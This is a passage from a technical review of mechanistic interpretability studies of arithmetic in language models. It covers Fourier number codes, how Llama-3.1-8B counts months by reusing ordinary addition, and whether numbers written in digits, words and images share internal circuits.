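The model made no mistakes in addition, so there were no errors to predict. In multiplication, errors were more common when the probe failed, though most answers were still right. The figures imply that the model was wrong on about 23 per cent of the problems where the probe failed, compared with 4 per cent of those where it succeeded.

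For division, by contrast, the probe found the correct result just as often when the model was wrong as when it was right. Either the model has the result and fails to write it, or the probe itself does part of the division. The probe also had many chances to succeed, because a correct result in any layer counted. The paper reports a clearer separation between right and wrong answers when the probe is tracked layer by layer, and suggests that the precision of the wave pattern may determine accuracy.

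The researchers also steered wrong calculations towards the wave pattern for the correct result. This corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors, so the model can use a code of this kind to produce an answer. This doesn't show that an imprecise code caused the errors, because the researchers supplied the correct result and chose the steering strength that worked best for each layer.

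For addition, the probe could read the exact sum from fairly early layers. This conflicts with Zhou and colleagues' view that a model starts with an approximate sum and gradually refines it. They applied GPT-2-XL's final readout to its intermediate states, and between layers 20 and 30 the result was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right sum. Those errors may have occurred because a readout made for the last layer is a poor way to read earlier ones.

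### Periodic spikes without readable remainders

Waves of period 2, 5 and 10 show up as spikes in a Fourier analysis. *Convergent Evolution* gives strong reasons not to treat these spikes as a sign that a model can work with remainders. They appear in the number embeddings of every pretrained model the paper examined, including older word vectors that don't come from language models. Counts of how often each number occurs in text have the same spikes, presumably because people favour round numbers.

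They then trained several kinds of network on the same 10 billion tokens of text and used linear probes to predict remainders from the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 96 for the remainder after division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Gated DeltaNet, a newer network that processes text in sequence, scored 95 and 78. An LSTM, an older sequential network, scored about chance, although its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

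A one-dimensional example from the paper explains how this can happen. Suppose that a model stores each number from 0 to 999 as

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (number of complete tens in n)

If B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 5 lie between 25 and 28, and those ending in 6 start at 30, so a linear probe can easily separate the ten groups of numbers that share a last digit. If B is 31, the number 95 is stored at 304, between 94 at 299 and 96 at 309, and the numbers ending in 5 are scattered from 25 to 3,094, so a linear probe does barely better than guessing. The wave of period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends on the distance between the groups' averages and not on the spread within each group.

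The LSTM has this problem in many dimensions. Giving it a residual stream like a transformer's raised its score for division by 10 from about chance to 39.

Changing the training text again produced spikes without readable remainders. When the researchers replaced every number in the text with a random one, preserving only the overall frequencies, a transformer still developed the spikes, but its remainder scores fell to chance. Keeping realistic sequences of numbers but moving them into unrelated text lowered the score for division by 10 from 85 to 29. Number frequencies alone are enough to produce the spikes, but readable remainders depend on the contexts in which the numbers occur.

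A model can also learn addition without this code. The researchers trained transformers only on sums in which both numbers and the result fitted into single tokens. Their embeddings had no readable remainders, but one of the training runs still learned to generalise. When the sums had up to nine digits, and so needed several tokens, the probes for 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfect. Each token of such a sum holds three digits, so the model has to compute

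c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching three-digit blocks and the carry is 0 or 1. The task itself therefore requires remainders. These probes examined only the embeddings, so the models trained on short sums might still compute remainders in later layers.

The main results for GPT-2-XL and GPT-J survive this criticism, because the researchers changed the waves and saw the answers change. The evidence for Phi-2 is weaker, because it consists of spikes and of errors that are multiples of 10.

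### Whether the models have learned to add

The internal evidence confirms that these models compute sums rather than just retrieving a stored answer for each pair. GPT-J builds a state for the sum from its two inputs, and changing the size or remainder information in GPT-2-XL produces the predicted mistakes. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an "addition module" in Llama-3.1-8B that the model also uses to reason about months and days.

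The evidence refines the attribution by showing that the models don't add the way schools teach. They seem to compute the size and the last digits of the sum separately, without an obvious carry, and many neurons contribute to the result. This method is known only for a limited range of numbers, because the studies behind the Fourier, Clock and heuristics accounts used only sums of numbers that fit into one token. GPT-J also appears to represent numbers of 100 or more differently from smaller ones.

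These models have an addition procedure if that means any computation that uses shared parts to turn two numbers into their sum, even if the parts are heuristics. If a procedure must be a single rule that combines every pair in the same way, we don't know whether they have one, because nobody has isolated the step at which the two numbers combine. A rotation would meet this stricter standard, but a table of last digits with a rough estimate of size would not.

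## Counting forward in months and weekdays

Language models arrange the months in a circle, and some of them are good at answering questions such as which month is six months after August. They could do this by moving round the circle. If January is at 30 degrees and each later month is 30 degrees further on, half a turn from August, at 240 degrees, leads to February, at 60 degrees. Behaviour and probes support this explanation, but patching experiments on Llama-3.1-8B are evidence against it.

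### Circles of days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the circles with an automated search. They ran sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped features that pointed in similar directions, and plotted the part of the hidden states that each group accounted for. One group showed the days of the week in a circle in calendar order, and another showed the months in the same way. In Mistral's circle of months, "winter" falls between December and January.

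Researchers then gave models prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, while Mistral got 125 and 31 right. GPT-2 also represents months and weekdays in circles, but it got only 10 and 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing, so having these circles isn't enough for a model to count forward correctly.

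To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circles, Engels and colleagues changed the hidden state at the token for the starting day or month. They set its position on the circle to that of a different day or month, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping the whole hidden state. They concluded that the circles are the "fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks.

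The experiment is good evidence that the models can read the starting month from the circle, but it doesn't show that they move round it. Suppose the intervention turns August into September. The answer to "six months after August" should then change from February to March whether the model moves halfway round the circle or looks up the month's number, adds six and converts the total back into a month.

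Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer, at layer 25 of Mistral, but only after subtracting everything that the starting day and the number of days could explain separately. The experiments don't show how the model gets from the circle for the starting day to the circle for the answer.

### Questions that run past December

Feucht and colleagues studied this intermediate step in Llama-3.1-8B by asking it questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock, such as "What month is six months after August?" When it had to count forward by at most one full cycle, the model got 82 per cent of the questions right for months, 92 per cent for weekdays and 97 per cent for hours.

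They also asked it to count forward by up to two full cycles. The table shows accuracy on all these questions, split by whether the count runs past the end of the first year, week or day.

| | Stays within the cycle | Runs past the end |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

This difference would be odd if the model rotated, because half a turn is the same operation wherever it starts. Larger numbers could explain part of the difference, since questions that run past the end usually involve counting further. But even for counts of at most 12 months, the paper's figures imply that Llama correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the year and only 52 of the 78 (67 per cent) that run past December.

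This clue disappears with another prompt. The closely related Llama 3 8B correctly answered 77 of the 78 questions that run past December in Engels and colleagues' version of the task. Their scoring was lenient, because it compared only the logits of valid answers, but the results still show no sign that December is special. Wording also mattered a great deal in Feucht and colleagues' tests, where accuracy fell from 81 to 19 per cent when they asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

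Llama-3.1-8B is also poor at the same arithmetic in mathematical form, such as (6 + 8) mod 12, so it can't easily apply whatever method it uses for months to problems written only in numbers.

### Fourteen before February

To find where the model combines the starting point with the number to count forward, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search at the last token of the prompt. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could patch each in its own subspace, and the model gave the predicted answer at least 93 per cent of the time in all three tasks. Just after that MLP, patches to the starting month mostly stopped working, while patches to the result succeeded 85 per cent of the time for months, 98 per cent for weekdays and 94 per cent for hours. The MLP in layer 18 therefore does much of the combining.

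If it did so by rotation, the result should appear on a circle of months at this point. Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence on its own, because they searched only the five directions of greatest variation, and a search of that kind also missed the answer circle in Mistral.

Feucht and colleagues' patches between different tasks are much stronger evidence. When they patched the result of 6 + 8 from an ordinary sum into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patches from sums into month questions worked about as often as the model answers equivalent questions correctly by itself. When they patched the result of "six months after August" into a different sum, the model tended to answer 14. Patches from months into sums never made the model more likely to name a month, and they produced the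 expected total more than 60 per cent of the time. That figure includes answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent the hundreds when it counts months.

One month after February and seven months after August are both March, so the two questions share a position on a circle of 12, but their totals are 3 and 15. If the state at layer 18 held only a position on that circle, patching it into a sum would have the same effect in both cases. The patches gave different numbers, which followed the totals, and this counts against a circle of months.

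These results are also much less open to the usual worry that distributed alignment search finds shortcuts. Feucht and colleagues ran the search separately for each task, then combined the subspaces for months and addition, which together have at most 24 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. Neither search was trained on patches between months and numbers, so neither could have learned to turn "six months after August" into 14.

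The same method helps locate the model's mistakes. Twenty months after October is June, and the total is 10 + 20 = 30. Llama gets this question wrong, but patching its result into a sum can still produce 30. Across all the month questions Llama answered wrongly, patching recovered the correct total 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the addition had worked, and the error arose when the model converted the total into a month.

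The other 37 per cent needn't be failed additions. The success rate over all the month questions was also only somewhat above 60 per cent, so the patches may fail that often anyway. Separate evidence also points to an error in the last step, converting the total to a month. When Feucht and colleagues patched totals from ordinary sums into the month questions, the model converted small totals well and larger ones badly, much as it does when it works out the total itself, so a correct total was not enough to fix the answers.

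Converting a total of up to 12 into a month requires only knowing the order of the months, while converting 30 also requires subtracting two full years. Accuracy on months was 100 per cent for totals up to 12, but fell to 68 per cent for totals up to 24 and 31 per cent beyond that. The study doesn't explain how the model does this conversion.

### Neurons shared with ordinary addition

Feucht and colleagues next looked at how the model represents the totals. They trained probes on ordinary sums to find Fourier features, the circular codes that other studies had linked to addition. The most prominent periods were 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. When they applied the probes to questions about months, weekdays and hours, they found circles with the same periods.

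These circles can put totals at different angles when a circle of months would put them at the same angle. On a circle of period 12, both 2 and 14 are at 60 degrees. On a circle of period 10, 2 is at 72 degrees and 14 is at 144 degrees.

They then searched layer 18 for the neurons that write these totals. For each of the layer's 14,336 neurons, they measured how much of its output direction lay within the subspace for the result of a sum. They chose a threshold by eye, and 28 neurons passed it. The same threshold selected 16 neurons for months and 15 for weekdays, all among the 28. For hours, all but one of the selected neurons were among the 28.

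The table shows the effect of switching off either these neurons or all the others in the layer's MLP, for counts of up to one full cycle. The normal accuracies differ slightly from those above because the paper's figures vary between experiments.

| | Normal | Only the 28 neurons | Without the 28 neurons | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
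| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 neurons lowers accuracy far more than removing the other 14,308, so the 28 matter for counting months as well as for adding. But the model still scores well above chance without them, so other parts of the network must also contribute.

The neurons fall into groups by period, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. Two of the neurons deal with odd and even totals. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only those two, some probability moved from the correct month to the months next to it.

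This is also the closest anyone has come to isolating the step that combines two numbers into one, which the studies of plain addition couldn't do. Each neuron multiplies two signals computed from the hidden state. On questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one signal that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, for example, the first signal responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the second to additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. Adding angles requires products of this kind, so the model may be adding angles after all, on circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12. But that neuron also resembles an entry in a table of remainders, and the study doesn't show which description is better.

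The steering results are less convincing than the patching results. Feucht and colleagues moved the hidden state to the positions that a chosen total would have on the decimal circles. For "four months after March", where the total is 7, steering towards 6 should produce June. With the tenfold scaling mentioned earlier, this worked well on average, but results varied widely between prompts. Steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

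Weekdays fit the account least well, perhaps because they have no standard numbering. Patches from weekday questions into sums gave totals that were 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as day 0, which makes Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues chose both numberings to fit the results and describe this part of their account as messy. The neuron experiments still support a shared mechanism for weekdays, but it is unclear exactly which numbers the model adds.

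### Matching distances near the output

Another paper from an overlapping team at the company Goodfire seems to suggest the opposite. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the same model on nearly the same questions and found that its internal geometry closely matches its behaviour.

They took the hidden states at the last token in layer 28, averaged them over all the questions with the same correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. For months and weekdays, the curve was a closed loop. They did the same with the model's output probabilities, which also form a loop in calendar order, because even when the model gives one day a high probability, it gives most of the remaining probability to the days next to it.

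To compare the loops, they needed a distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q. They used the Hellinger distance:

d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖/√2

This distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A model certain of March would be at distance 1 from both a model certain of April and a model certain of August. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore added up small steps along the output curve, which makes August further from March than April is. The table shows how well these distances correlate with two kinds of distance between the hidden states. It also includes two tasks in which the model counted forward in letters of the alphabet or added years to someone's age.

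| | Distance along the internal curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | .99 | .89 |
| Months | .89 | .53 |
| Letters | .999 | .71 |
| Ages | .999 | .36 |

Even a correlation of .999 in the first column shows only that the ages have the same order and relative spacing on both curves, not that the curves bend in the same way. If two curves pass through the ages from 10 to 100 in order, with even spacing, the distances along them correlate perfectly whatever their shapes. The comparison in the second column is also rather unfair, because it is between straight lines inside the model and curved paths in the output.

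The steering experiments add causal evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues moved the hidden state at layer 28 from one answer to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, the probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Averaged over the four tasks, the outputs on the straight path were, by their measure, 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on the curve. But part of this difference may come from the procedure, because straight-line steering replaced the whole hidden state, while steering along the curve replaced only 64 dimensions of it.

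The researchers also worked backwards, choosing an orderly sequence of outputs and searching for internal states that would produce it. The path through these states followed the internal curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of .77 compared with .42 for weekdays and .75 compared with .32 for months.

This is consistent with the finding that Llama adds 6 and 8. At layer 18 the model is still working out the total, and it represents 2 and 14 differently. The circle of answers appears in layers 22 to 25, once the model has begun to convert the total into a month. By layer 28, a few layers before the output, it has nearly finished. Wurgaft and colleagues chose layer 28 because they wanted the geometry to be fully computed, and they acknowledge that they didn't manipulate any intermediate quantities. Their results describe how the model represents its answer after the computation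 that Feucht and colleagues traced.

A researcher who saw only the output probabilities could therefore reconstruct the circle of months and correctly predict what layer 28 looks like. They would probably also conclude, wrongly, that the model counts round that circle. The output is February whether the model makes a half turn or adds 6 and 8, and the number 14 never appears in it. The only behavioural sign of the addition here is the drop in accuracy past December, and that drop depends on the prompt.

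### Seven separate days

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) questions the circle itself, testing whether the points between two weekdays carry meaning in a model. Engels and colleagues had suggested that they do, since "very late on Monday" lies slightly closer to Tuesday than "Monday" does. The orderly steering along the curve at layer 28 seemed to support this.

Gupta and colleagues instead steered Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday circle at layer 2, so that almost the whole network could process the change. The output hardly changed near each day and shifted quickly between days, as it would if the model had seven separate states. Steering at layer 28 gave smoother changes, probably because so little processing remains after that layer.

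They also reproduced the effect of the time of day but found it very small. Stating the hour moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. When they pushed a weekday halfway towards its neighbour, the model's predicted departure time for a train changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by between one and two hours, so the model does represent time of day, but not in the weekday circle.

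In prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the hidden state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the sentence became less certain. The gaps between days therefore do not represent doubt about which day it is either.

Seven separate states don't rule out rotation, since counting in whole days needs only seven positions. But they weaken the idea that the rotation can stop at any angle, which is partly why rotation seems plausible. Gupta and colleagues accept that weekdays may be especially likely to have separate states because there are only seven of them, and that low sensitivity to small changes is an uncertain sign of a separate state.

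### Beyond one model

The internal findings for months and hours in Llama-3.1-8B are evidence against the claim that the model computes the answer by moving round the circle for that concept. The findings for weekdays are also evidence against it, but they are less clear. The narrower claim that models use circular codes for days and months still holds, since changing the code for the starting month changes the answer.

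Other models may count differently. Mistral 7B's mistakes, which Engels and colleagues list in full, depend much less on whether the count passes December than Llama-3.1-8B's do. Mistral got 6 of the 66 questions within the year wrong and 13 of the 78 that run past its end. Of these 19 wrong answers, 17 were one month too early. Either a rotation that stops slightly short or a total that is one too low would produce such errors. Patching Mistral's month questions into ordinary sums would help distinguish these explanations, because the patches should reveal totals only if the second is right.

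Model size may matter too. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) set up new orders in the prompt that conflicted with familiar ones, and asked Gemma and Qwen models what came next. In the larger models, replacing one item's hidden state with another's made the model name the second item's successor in the new order. This effect was weaker or reversed in the smaller models. Results for August from an 8-billion-parameter Llama may therefore not hold for a larger model, even one from the same family.

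## The same number in digits, words, code and other formats

A capable model can add 44 and 22 whether the sum is written in digits, in words, as a story about apples or as a line of Python, which suggests that it uses a single abstract number concept for all four. But de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* that many models that add well in digits fail on the same sums in words. These models might have separate machinery for each format, or shared machinery that some formats fail to engage.

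If a model has one concept of a number for all formats, the same components should matter in each format, and an encoding that researchers find in one should work in another. Patching a number's internal representation from a sum in digits into a sum in words should also change the answer to match the patched number.

### Three meanings of "shared"

Researchers use "shared" to mean three different things. A model may use the same neurons for two formats, store numbers from both along the same directions in the hidden state, or only arrange the numbers in the same pattern, so that the distances between numbers match across formats.

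Suppose a model stores 1, 2 and 3 at the points (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) when it reads digits, and at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3) when it reads words. The distances between the numbers are the same in both formats, but the two sets of points lie along perpendicular directions. Patching the first coordinate can turn a 2 into a 3 in digits, but the same patch doesn't change the number in words. To make the change work for words, a researcher would first have to rotate it by 90 degrees.

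The claim that two formats share neurons is the strongest of these. Each neuron's output direction is fixed, so neurons that write a number in both formats write it along the same directions. Matching distances between numbers are the weakest evidence for a single concept. A model could learn separate, unconnected representations for the two formats, and the distances would still match if both put the numbers in order with similar spacing.

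### The same neurons

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons shared across formats in three Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as plain sums, Python code and word problems, then used patching to rank neurons by their effect on the answer, separately for each format and operation. They patched only at the last token and in the later layers.

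In the largest model, 784 neurons mattered to addition in all three formats. The method keeps the top 200 of the 14,336 neurons in each of 16 layers, and three random selections of that size would share less than one neuron in total. The model kept nearly all of its score on addition and subtraction when the researchers left a large enough set of shared neurons unchanged and replaced the activity of all the other neurons in those layers with averages. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact, so the test covers only the last stage of the computation.

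Naganna and colleagues took calculations that a model got right in code or in a word problem but wrong as a plain sum, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 per cent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that failures mostly come from how a shared circuit is activated, not from separate circuits.

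But the patch may just copy in the finished answer. It starts at layer 16, and from layer 19 a linear probe can usually decode the answer at this token. The neurons' labels also suggest this. Naganna and colleagues sorted the neurons by the kinds of rule that the bag-of-heuristics study had proposed, and for plain addition about 79 per cent of the labels describe the result, while the rest describe the numbers being added. If the failed run went wrong earlier, for example by bringing the wrong numbers to the last token, copying in the answer would still correct it.

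A donor run with different numbers could show that the patch transplants an answer, for example if copying from 20 + 30 in code made a failed 44 + 22 come out as 50. The paper describes this control, but its results cover only matching donors and random neurons.

The shared neurons also don't behave identically in every format. For addition, 54 per cent of them received the same set of labels in all three formats, but for the other operations only 20 to 25 per cent did. These rates are well above chance, though some agreement is expected because a neuron's output direction is fixed and many of the labels depend on which answers it promotes.

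Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, searched the whole network, including attention. They gave five models sums such as 2 * 1 + 3, in digits or in words, and for each format found a circuit made up of the most important 2.5 per cent of the connections. They then tested each circuit on the other format. In four of the five models, it preserved at least 87 per cent as much of the score as that format's own circuit did. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for words preserved only 63 per cent as much of the score on digits as the circuit for digits did.

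They also asked the models to spell out the same expressions, such as "2 * 1 + 3", without calculating them. The circuit depends more on the task than on the notation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for sums in digits did 94 per cent as well as the native circuit on sums in words, but only 47 per cent as well on spelling out, even though that input was also in digits.

These percentages need a baseline, because even circuits for unrelated tasks overlap in what they can do. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" did 40 per cent as well on sums as the arithmetic circuit. The circuits for sums are incomplete, preserving at most about 60 per cent of the full model's score. The main tests covered only the first token of each answer.

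### The same directions

*Beyond the Readout* tested whether Gemma4-12B-it, which feeds text and images into the same residual stream, represents numbers along the same directions in both. The model solved addition and subtraction problems, presented as text or images, with answers from 0 to 99. For example, it could reach 52 from 17 + 35 in text or from 91 − 39 in an image. For each of the four combinations of operation and format, the researchers used distributed alignment search to learn a 22-dimensional subspace at the last token in layer 43 of 48. Patching this subspace changed the model's complete answer as intended in roughly 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

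They then used a subspace from one combination to patch another. Both hidden states in the patch came from the second combination, so only the subspace's directions came from the first. In the table, 100 per cent means the borrowed subspace worked as well as the second combination's own, and 0 means it did no better than a random one.

| Change | Adjustment to the patch | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|
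| Addition to subtraction or back, same medium | None | 77.3% |
| Text to image or back, same operation | None | 53.2% |
| Text to image or back, same operation | Rotation | 71.8% |
| Text to image or back, same operation | Rotation and one change of scale | 91.4% |
| Text to image or back, same operation | Any linear map | 96.3% |

The directions are therefore partly shared between text and images, and more fully between addition and subtraction. Rotating and rescaling the change recovers most of the missing effect. The scale from text to images is about 0.65, so the same change of number covers about a third less distance in images. Chaining a rotation for the medium with one for the operation recovered 79.9 per cent of the effect, almost as much as the 80.7 per cent from a rotation fitted directly.

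In the paper's control, changing the scale without rotating recovered almost nothing, but this is weak evidence that the subspaces have different directions. Each learned subspace has its own arbitrary set of axes, so even two identical subspaces would need some rotation to match their coordinates. The evidence for different directions is the 53.2 per cent figure, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

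All four combinations also end with the model writing the same digits, so their codes might match only because they lead to the same output. To check this, the researchers split each subspace into the two parts described earlier. The part that drives the next digit has nine dimensions, because the scores for the ten digits differ along only nine independent directions. The other part has the remaining 13.

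Those 13 dimensions still identify the number. The researchers fitted rotations between the four combinations using 80 of the possible answers, then tried to match the other 20. The closest match was correct 75.5 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for random subspaces that also had no direct effect on the next digit. A code for the last digit alone would identify only about 45 per cent of a random set of 20 answers, so these dimensions must encode more than the last digit.

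Changing the 13 dimensions mostly affects the digits after the first. When the researchers took these 13 from a run whose answer was 57 and the other nine from a run whose answer was 52, the model answered 57 in 69.2 per cent of cases. When they took the 13 from an unrelated number instead, it answered 57 in only 8.9 per cent. Changing the 13 alone produced the complete new answer in at most 6.4 per cent of cases, because the first digit usually stayed the same. In Ministral-3-14B, the same kind of swap redirected the second digit in 39 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent without it.

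This is good evidence for a representation that lasts beyond the choice of the next digit, but it may represent only the number the model is about to write. When Gemma only had to repeat a number such as 43, its state matched the arithmetic states at least as well as those matched each other after rotation. The experiment doesn't show that the model also represents the numbers it reads in this way, which a general number concept would require. It also didn't test number words or code. The closest evidence on different notations within text is that probes transfer poorly between ordinary decimals and scientific notation.

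### The same pattern of distances

*The Representational Geometry of Number* studies the numbers themselves rather than answers to sums. The researchers gave BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math the sentences mentioned earlier about the numbers 1 to 9, and treated each kind of sentence, such as those about quantity or order, as a separate task.

To compare the patterns for two tasks, the researchers used *Procrustes analysis*, which shifts, rotates and rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible. If X and Y hold the hidden states for the nine numbers in the two tasks, the remaining mismatch is

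M² = min ‖sXR + t − Y‖²

where R is a rotation, s a change of scale and t a shift applied to every point. The average mismatch was about 0.010. When the researchers shuffled which number was which, it rose to between 0.077 and 0.273.

The comparison with shuffled numbers matters more than the 0.010 itself. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, nine points can all be about equally far apart, and such points can be rotated onto each other fairly well whatever their labels. That may be why even the shuffled numbers fitted quite closely. The correct labels still fitted much better, so the tasks share a pattern.

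The directions differ much more. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually accounted for less than 20 per cent of the variation in another. The highest figures, 36 to 42 per cent, were for the sentences about the next and previous number. A method that looks for matching linear combinations in two tasks found correlations mostly between .80 and .90. However, such correlations tend to be high with few examples, and the paper gives no shuffled baseline.

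Most of these measurements compare tasks written in digits, so they provide less evidence about different formats. The evidence on digits and words comes mainly from plots, where they occupy separate regions but have nearly parallel layouts. In Qwen2.5-Math, odd and even numbers also separate along the same line in both formats. The study used no patching or steering, so it can't show that the model uses the common pattern to connect "3" with "three".

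Whether a model has one number concept therefore depends on what "one" means. Across text formats, the same late neurons often help produce the answer. Between text and images, the pattern carries over well, but only some of the directions do. Cacioli also found that equal quantities in different units have dissimilar hidden states, which is another reason not to assume a common code for every quantity.

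### Separate machinery or machinery that isn't engaged

De Varda and colleagues studied failures across formats in 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models added and subtracted two or three numbers written in digits or in English, Spanish or Italian words. For each format, the researchers identified the 1 per cent of MLP neurons at the last token that contributed most to the difference between the model's answers to problems such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22. The last column shows the approximate share of these neurons that were also selected for digits, converted from the researchers' overlap score.

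| Format | Median accuracy | Neurons shared with digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 13% |

Random sets of neurons would share about 1 per cent, so the overlap is well above chance but still low. The models got most of the word problems wrong, so the "Italian circuit" largely consists of neurons that produce wrong answers. The low overlap therefore may not mean that the models have separate circuits for words.

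Individual problems are more informative. A model almost always got a problem written in words wrong when it hardly used its digit circuit, and it was right more often, though far from always, when it used the circuit more. The median correlation between use of the circuit and a correct answer was .38 in English, .32 in Spanish and .29 in Italian. De Varda and colleagues then checked the result by actually patching the models, since their main method only estimates the effect of patching. Again, the models were right more often on the problems where the digit circuit had the largest effect.

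Another test, on Llama-3.1-8B, used problems chosen so that the model was right 80 per cent of the time in every format. The circuit from any one format then predicted success in all the others, even from Italian to digits. We would expect this if all the formats draw on the same circuit to different degrees, but it is hard to explain if each language has its own arithmetic circuit.

The evidence doesn't prove that failing to engage the circuit causes the errors. Some sums may be easier in every format and also engage the circuit more strongly. A correlation of .38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in success. The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success about as well as circuit engagement did in English, and better in the other two languages.

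In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three vision-language models five tasks, including counting and arithmetic, in both text and pictures. On average, the circuits for the two versions shared only 18 per cent of their components. Swapping the components that process the question, or those that produce the answer, between the two circuits reduced performance only slightly, while swapping those that process the text or picture itself reduced it much more. Different components can therefore do the same job, so counting shared components can underestimate how much two formats have in common.

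Nikankin and colleagues also found that the hidden states for pictures come to resemble those for text only in later layers, too late to have much effect on the rest of the computation. When they copied these later states back into earlier layers, the accuracy gap between pictures and text shrank by a third on average. This is evidence that later processing can handle both formats once the input is in a suitable form. It is better evidence than copying in an answer would be, because it adds no information from a successful run.

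In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) argue that the number codes themselves are separate for text and pictures. They trained a small model to count up to 99 characters in text, but only up to 49 stones in pictures of a Go board. It never gave the right number for pictures with 50 or more stones. But when asked whether a picture had as many stones as a text had characters, it was right more than 70 per cent of the time with up to 99 stones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

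Pang and colleagues conclude that the model has one code for quantities it sees and another for quantities it reads. The comparison task doesn't fit this conclusion well, since the model must somehow relate the two quantities to tell whether they match. Their other evidence is that the picture encoder holds the right count, but they got that count by training a probe to detect a stone at each point of the board and adding up the detections themselves. This shows that the encoder registers every stone, but not that the model has counted them. The experiment does show that learning number words from text doesn't automatically teach a model to apply them to pictures.

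Prompting alone can narrow some gaps in accuracy between number formats. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that accuracy falls substantially when numbers appear in scripts or formats that are rare in training text. Giving the models solved examples, or a list of which numeral stands for which, greatly narrowed the gap. That a list of symbols helped so much suggests the models already had arithmetic they could apply to those numerals.

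Failures between text formats seem more likely to come from a model not properly using shared mechanisms than from each format having its own. Llama's reuse of ordinary addition for calculations with months is consistent with this. Internal evidence suggests that the formats have separate input stages that lead to partly shared computation. This evidence is much stronger for answers than for the numbers a model reads.

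A more direct test would use a sum that a model solves in digits but not in words. A researcher would copy the hidden states at 44 and 22 from the digit prompt into the positions where "forty-four" and "twenty-two" end, in layers before the model adds them. If the answer changed to sixty-six, the model could already add the numbers but had failed to convert the words into a form it could use. Copying 45 instead of 44 should then give sixty-seven, which would confirm that the model was doing the addition itself.

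## What successes, failures and located circuits allow one to infer

A model that correctly adds 44 and 22 in digits may fail on the same sum in words. The failure doesn't show that the model lacks a concept of number, nor does the success show that it has a general method of adding. Queloz and Beckmann argue that both inferences are risky because attention heads and MLPs all add their results to the same residual stream. Many mechanisms of uneven quality therefore contribute to each answer, and no single mechanism controls the result. They call this *polyphony* and compare it to a jury whose members change every morning and leave notes for the next day's panel, so that outsiders can't tell from its single verdict who contributed what.

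A person who can explain a method can usually apply it and spot mistakes in it, so we treat one ability as evidence of the others. Queloz and Beckmann accept that human thinking also has many parts, but argue that people coordinate those parts well enough for such inferences to work, and that language models don't yet.

### Failing with a sound mechanism

A model can have a sound mechanism for a task and still fail, and Queloz and Beckmann list four ways this can happen. The prompt may not activate the mechanism. The mechanism may be active but misapplied. Other mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have too little computation available before it has to answer.

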